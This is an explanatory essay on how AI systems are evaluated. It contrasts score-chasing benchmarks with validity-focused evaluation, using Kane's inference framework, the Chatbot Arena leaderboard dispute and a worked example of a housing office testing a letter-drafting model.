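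Finding more cancers at screening does not necessarily prevent deaths. A closer indication is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interval cancers affect fewer than two women in a thousand, so with about 53,000 women in each group, a 12% difference is about ten cases. Outcomes this rare are hard to measure even in a trial more than ten times the size of Penda's.

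The published percentages also imply that most of the extra cancers found at screening did not correspond to fewer interval cancers. Suppose two groups of equal size had 100 interval cancers without AI and 88 with it. Detection rates of 73.8% and 80.5% then mean that screening found about 282 cancers without AI and 363 with it, which is 81 more, while interval cancers fell by only 12. Some of the other 69 may be cancers that a later screening would have caught, and those women benefit from earlier treatment. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and those women would be treated unnecessarily. To tell these apart, researchers will need to follow the women for longer and count advanced cancers and deaths.

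## How validity-focused evaluation differs from metric-focused evaluation

In the Swedish screening trial, the designers chose measurements to inform a decision that health services face, whereas most published AI results start from a test. *Metric-focused evaluation* treats the score on an agreed test as the result to report and improve. *Validity-focused evaluation* starts from a claim about real-world use and gathers evidence for each step in the reasoning from the score to that claim.

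| | Metric-focused | Validity-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A test that everyone agrees to use | A claim, such as "this system can draft our letters" |
| Product | A score and a place in a ranking | A claim with stated limits, plus the evidence for and against it |
| What counts as improvement | A higher score | Better results in use, or stronger evidence for the claim |
| What shows failure | A rival's higher score | Evidence that a step from score to claim doesn't hold |

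Both kinds of evaluation need benchmarks. METR's maintainer study, for example, took its items from SWE-bench Verified, on which developers had competed for years.

### Why a shared test is worth having

In 1966 the AI researchers Minsky and Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. Freiesleben and Zezulka use this episode to show how far early promises in AI exceeded results. When DARPA later introduced benchmarks to track the projects it funded, it used what David Donoho and others have described as the Common Task Framework. Entrants all work on the same narrow problem with the same training data, and the organiser scores their systems on data they haven't seen.

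A test like this is easy to run once it exists. Weidinger and colleagues point out that researchers could run early language benchmarks on a laptop in a few hours. The results are comparable because every system is tested on the same items. They are also hard to dispute, so a student can show that a method beats a famous laboratory's without having to persuade anyone that it ought to work.

Much of machine learning's progress came from metric-focused evaluation. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet beat its competitors on ImageNet by about 11 percentage points, which helped start the deep learning revolution. Researchers then adopted training techniques such as dropout and batch normalisation because they raised ImageNet scores. The reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Under what Moritz Hardt calls the "iron rule" of machine learning, a new method must beat the best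 existing score.

Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study by Salaudeen and Hardt, who took six important algorithms that had raised ImageNet scores, trained them on a different image dataset, and found similar gains. People had competed on ImageNet scores for years without first validating them, yet the scores turned out to support claims about which algorithms classify images better.

Shared tests work especially well when the test is close to the goal. In a long-running contest called CASP, entrants predict the shapes of proteins and the organisers compare the predictions with shapes found by experiment. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis's system far outperformed earlier methods there, and they shared in a Nobel Prize in 2024. A biologist who needs the shape of a protein wants almost exactly what CASP measures, but no test is that close to what someone wants from a helpful assistant.

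### What happens when people aim at the score

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. How much a benchmark is damaged by becoming a target depends on what people do to raise the score. ImageNet was a target for years and its rankings held up, so the popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is too strong.

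Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, and each version's score is

score = quality + quirk + luck.

Quality is what users need. Quirk is anything else about the model that reliably raises its score, and luck is chance variation between runs of the test. If the three vary independently, with bell-shaped distributions and standard deviations of 10, 10 and 5 points, the scores have a standard deviation of √(100 + 100 + 25), or 15 points. The highest-scoring of the ten versions scores, on average, about 23 points above the mean. About 10 of those points come from quality, 10 from quirk and 3 from luck.

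Choosing the top scorer improves quality, but by less than half as much as the score suggests. Testing the winner again removes the effect of luck, but not the effect of quirks that raise its score without improving quality. If the developer also trains the model to raise its score, these quirks may grow faster than quality because they are often easier to add.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied selection for the score on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes if there are no ties.

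The team analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that some developers had tested many versions privately and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4, while academic laboratories had none during the months the team observed. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

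To see how much private testing could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One received a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena, the company behind the site, correctly objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the ratings' margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. But a developer who can publish the better of two results benefits from chance even when the models are identical. With 27 identical copies and the same margins, the best would on average score about 22 points above its true rating.

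LMArena put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new votes arrive. This is consistent with the 22 points, because luck has less effect when there are more votes. Simulations by Singh and colleagues gave much larger effects, but LMArena is right that the size of these effects depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. The paper also reports the effects inconsistently, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another, so the evidence for a large boost from luck alone is weak.

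Real differences between versions do not disappear with new votes. LMArena considers this a strength, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That reasoning holds if the model voters prefer is also the one that serves users best. The Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was not the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the listed version was customised to optimise for human preference. LMArena then added the downloadable version.

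Developers also receive prompts from the site and could train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In an experiment, the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would respond. The experiment still shows that a model can improve on one kind of test without improving much elsewhere.

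Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several versions privately. It marks a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the model's release, which addresses luck. Measuring how much of a lead comes from quirks of the benchmark would require comparing the ratings with a different outcome, such as whether users complete their work.

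### From a score to a decision

The education researcher Michael Kane worked out a general method for making such checks. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) treats validation as evaluating what people conclude from scores and do with them. The method divides the path from a performance to a decision into four inferences. In *Validation of educational assessments*, Cook and Hatala (2016) explain these inferences for tests of medical trainees, and the same inferences apply to AI systems with little change.

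| Inference | What has to be true | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Scoring*, from a performance to a score | The grader gives credit for the right things | Experts regrade a sample of answers |
| *Generalisation*, from the score to all similar tasks | The items are a large and fair enough sample | Results agree on new items of the same kind |
| *Extrapolation*, from similar tasks to real use | Doing well on the test goes with doing well at work | The same system's results on real tasks |
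| *Decision*, from real performance to an action | Acting on the result does more good than harm | Trials, results for different groups, monitoring |

The decision inference can fail even when a test measures what it should. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because many men without cancer have high readings, which lead to unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help. It is still useful for monitoring patients after treatment.

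In Kane's method, evaluators write down the intended use and everything that must be true for it to make sense, then test the most doubtful assumptions. Afterwards they weigh the evidence and narrow the claim if necessary. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the inferences to the spans of a bridge, since no one can cross if one span fails. For example, adding 10,000 items to a benchmark strengthens the generalisation inference but doesn't fix a grader that accepts bad answers.

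The evidence a claim needs depends on its scope. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it presented the model's GPQA score of 87% as a result for graduate-level reasoning. Reuel points out in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* that one reader may take this score to mean the model can write a research paper, while another may take it to mean the model can help with school homework.

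Salaudeen and colleagues first ask whether a claim is about a criterion or a construct. They then ask whether the evaluators measured it and, if not, how what they did measure is connected to it. They distinguish five forms of validity. Content validity is whether the test covers the relevant material, and external validity is whether the result holds in other settings. Criterion validity, which includes predictive validity, is agreement with another accepted measure or a later outcome. The other two are construct validity and consequential validity, which concerns what happens when people act on the score.

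GPQA almost directly measures whether a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The main doubts are whether its questions cover the subjects well and whether the result holds for questions in other styles. A claim that the model would pass a doctoral qualifying exam needs data showing that GPQA scores predict results on such exams. A claim about general reasoning needs all five kinds of evidence, including evidence that GPQA scores don't mainly reflect memorised facts.

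A benchmark that fails to support a broad claim can still support a narrower one, so developers may not have to discard it. Salaudeen and colleagues' framework doesn't determine how much evidence is enough. They recommend that the people affected by a decision agree in advance how much risk they will accept, and that they demand more evidence where mistakes could do more harm. A model that helps decide which patients to treat first would need much stronger evidence than one that solves puzzles in a game.

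### A housing office tests a letter writer

Suppose a city housing office wants a language model to draft its letters to tenants, with a caseworker checking each draft. The vendor reports a score of 92% on a benchmark of 500 items. Each item describes a made-up case, and an automated grader decides whether the letter passes. (All figures in this example are invented.)

The office starts with the scoring inference. Its caseworkers read 100 of the 460 letters that passed and all 40 that failed. They would send 93 of the 100 and 8 of the 40, so by their standard about

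(0.93 × 460 + 8) / 500 = 87%

of the letters are acceptable. The grader had checked names, dates and amounts, but it passed some letters that threatened legal action over a payment two days late.

Generalisation comes next. If the 500 items are independent draws from one population, the 92% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. If the vendor instead made them by filling each of 50 templates with ten sets of names and dates, results within a template may be similar. With a correlation of 0.5 within templates, the 500 items carry about as much information as 91 independent ones, and the margin rises to about 5.6 points. The office also writes some new items, in case the vendor trained the model on the old ones.

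To test extrapolation, the office randomly selects 200 real requests from the past three months and has the model draft a letter for each. Caseworkers accept 156 of the letters, or 78%, with a margin of error of about 5.7 points. This is 14 points below the benchmark score. About 5 of those points come from the lenient grader, and the other 9 probably reflect the difference between tidy made-up cases and real files, which contain old addresses and contradictory notes.

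The average also conceals a large difference between kinds of letter.

| Kind of letter | Drafts accepted | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs and appointments | 136 of 160 | 85% | about 79% to 91% |
| Rent arrears | 20 of 40 | 50% | about 35% to 65% |

To make a decision, the office needs to know whether the drafts would save time. If checking a draft takes r minutes, writing a letter by hand takes w minutes, and caseworkers accept a share p of the drafts and rewrite the rest from scratch, the average time per letter is

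r + (1 − p)w.

Suppose an office uses a model to draft letters, and staff check each draft and rewrite the unusable ones by hand. If checking takes r minutes, writing by hand takes w minutes, and a fraction p of drafts are usable, each letter takes an average of r + (1 − p)w minutes. This is less than w only if p is greater than r/w. A letter about repairs takes 12 minutes to write and 4 to check, and 85% of drafts are usable, so the average with the model is 4 + 0.15 × 12, or 5.8 minutes. An arrears letter takes 15 minutes to write and 8 to check, because a mistake could lead to someone losing their home. Half of these drafts are usable, so the average with the model is 8 + 0.5 × 15, or 15.5 minutes, slightly longer than writing by hand. The office decides to try the model only on letters about repairs and appointments.

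These estimates still come from a test in which caseworkers knew they were judging a machine. In a six-week pilot, the office randomly chooses which caseworkers get the model. It randomizes by caseworker rather than by letter so that nobody can hold back particular letters, as some developers did with tasks in METR's trial. The office measures how long the work actually takes, how often tenants call because they don't understand a letter, and how many repairs go ahead on the agreed day.

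A pilot of this size is too small to show whether the model causes rare but serious errors. If 1% of handwritten letters contain a serious error, the office would need about 2,300 letters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 2%, and more if errors cluster by caseworker. So after the pilot, the office keeps reading a random sample of the letters it sends. Even if it reads 300 and finds no serious error, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

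| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 92% on the benchmark | The model passes this grader on about 90% to 94% of similar items, if they are independent | Whether caseworkers would send the letters |
| 78% of real drafts | Caseworkers here would accept about 72% to 84% of drafts for a similar mix of letters | Whether accepted letters are correct and whether the office saves time |
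| Pilot | How the model changes working time and common problems | Rare errors and slow changes |
| Monitoring | Whether errors become more common as the model, the staff and the requests change | What would have happened without the model |

The benchmark is still useful, because a rival product that scores 96% is worth trying on the same 200 requests. After running several products and updates through both tests, the office can check whether gains on the benchmark predict gains on real drafts, much as drug researchers check a surrogate endpoint across trials.

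### What monitoring can change

The office may later find that it chose the wrong criterion, for instance if tenants can't understand letters that caseworkers like. Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons from older fields: measurements must apply to real-world performance, people must keep refining them, and institutions must support the work.

The history of car safety shows that refinement can change what people measure as well as how they measure it. At first the industry blamed accidents on drivers and responded with lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. As deaths kept rising, attention turned to how well a car protects the people inside it. In Europe, the idea of a safe car later expanded to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. This resembles the epistemic iteration that improved thermometers, except that people also changed their minds about what mattered.

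Reports from use can guide such changes. Weidinger and colleagues describe how an American database of problems after vaccination helped reveal heart inflammation in some recipients of a Covid-19 vaccine. Officials then issued a warning and adjusted their dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. AI evaluators have been slow to look at use. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system.

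Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, go further and propose making the effect on people the main result of an evaluation. Their May 2026 proposal is based on 28 cases in which AI systems did well on standard measures but disappointed in use. In one case, a widely used system for detecting sepsis performed well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients.

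They find three recurring failures. *Proxy displacement* is treating a convenient measure as the thing it stands for, as the office would if it relied on the automated grader. *Temporal collapse* is mistaking a short-term result for a lasting one. *Distributional concealment* is hiding poor results for some groups in an average, as the 78% figure hid the poor results on arrears letters.

Mondal and Bhardwaj define a system's *utility* as the change it makes to what a person can do:

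U = C_after − C_before.

C is a list of indicators, such as speed, accuracy and skill, because a single total could hide a loss in one of them. The baseline, C_before, can be what the person could do before using the system or what the person can do now without it. Suppose 85% of a caseworker's letters were good before the model arrived. A year later, 90% are good with the model, but only 78% are good when the caseworker writes without it. The model adds 12 points to what the caseworker can now do alone, but the caseworker's own skill has fallen by 7 points. An office that measured only the quality of the letters it sent would see a gain of 5 points and miss the loss of skill until the model was unavailable.

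In their four-stage procedure, evaluators list the people affected and their goals, choose indicators for each goal, predict how the system might change those indicators, and measure the changes over time for each group. The proposal clearly identifies what a benchmark leaves out, but the evidence for it is limited. Its cases were picked because a system disappointed, so they can't show how often good scores lead to bad results. The main worked example, a coding assistant that helps senior engineers and harms junior ones, is hypothetical.

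### Three objections

Developers may replace a model before a validation study of it is finished, but the evaluator doesn't have to start again with the next model. The housing office can reuse its 200 requests, its standard for acceptance and its calculation of time saved. Checking 200 new drafts at 4 minutes each takes about 13 hours. Large benchmarks can also take a lot of money and computing time. Weidinger and colleagues report that running one broad set of tests on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

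The objection is stronger for effects that take months to appear, such as a loss of skill. Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest simulating users with language models to predict these effects in days. In the Oxford medical trial, however, simulated patients did much better than real ones and behaved too much alike. To guard against such problems, Mondal and Bhardwaj would first calibrate the simulations against data from real use, and would never certify a system on simulation alone. For the first system of a new kind, collecting that data would still take months. An organisation that can't wait can limit the possible damage by starting with uses that are easy to reverse.

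People disagree about which criterion to use. Caseworkers may want letters that are quick to check, while tenants want letters they can understand and managers want fewer complaints. Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that benchmark designers make the same kind of choice without stating it, which is more subjective, and that evaluators can record their criteria before seeing any results. Recording them early stops a vendor from picking whichever measure came out best, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. In the Nigerian study, two groups of doctors judged the same care plans differently, and no statistical method could have decided which group was right. The office can report separate results for caseworkers and tenants, but someone still has to decide how much each should count.

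Critics also find Kane's method too flexible to be practical. *The interpretation-use argument*, a paper on assessment in health education, acknowledges this complaint but argues that the flexibility suits many kinds of assessment. The flexibility also lets an evaluator build a persuasive case from selected evidence, whereas argument can't change a model's rank on a leaderboard. Cook and Hatala compare the evaluator to a lawyer presenting a case and the test's potential users to the jury, which suggests that a vendor shouldn't judge its own case.

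**No developer can pilot a general-purpose model in every office, school and clinic that might use it.** Weidinger and colleagues suggest starting with the uses that carry the highest risk, such as those in medicine, law, education and finance, or with those that affect the most vulnerable people. They acknowledge that this is a value judgment. Freiesleben and Zezulka defend tests of general capabilities because people need some information that applies to many tasks. A buyer can use scores from these tests to shortlist models, then test those models on its own work.

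This division of labour doesn't help a developer who must decide whether a model is safe to release, because that decision covers every use, including deliberate misuse. The developer needs to know what the model can do at its most dangerous, and average results on typical tasks may be weak evidence of that. Keller and colleagues list how to distinguish best-case and worst-case performance from average reliability as an open question in AI measurement.

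### Who could do the work

Keller and colleagues work at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under the US government's AI Action Plan, NIST is responsible for leading the development of a science of AI measurement. CAISI builds evaluations in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity and studies methods that others could use. It considers some of the most basic questions unsolved, including how well pre-release tests predict a system's performance and risks after release, and notes that evaluators often neglect post-release testing.

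The European Union has stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (2026). The Commission could use these powers to check a developer's claims against evidence the developer hasn't published. But the law relies partly on benchmarks to classify models by systemic risk, and Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this classification could become meaningless if the benchmarks don't capture the risks.

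Salaudeen and colleagues propose that outside auditors join developers, subject experts and others in reviewing the evidence for a claim before anyone acts on it. An auditor could check whether a company set its criteria in advance, how many versions it tested and whether it reported all the results. What an auditor can find out will depend on how much access the company gives.

None of these bodies is likely to test letters for one housing office, so the office will have to read the drafts itself or pay someone to do so. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose a shared repository in which organisations record how AI systems performed after deployment, with restricted access to the detailed data. A second housing office could then start with the first one's figures and check them against a sample of its own letters.
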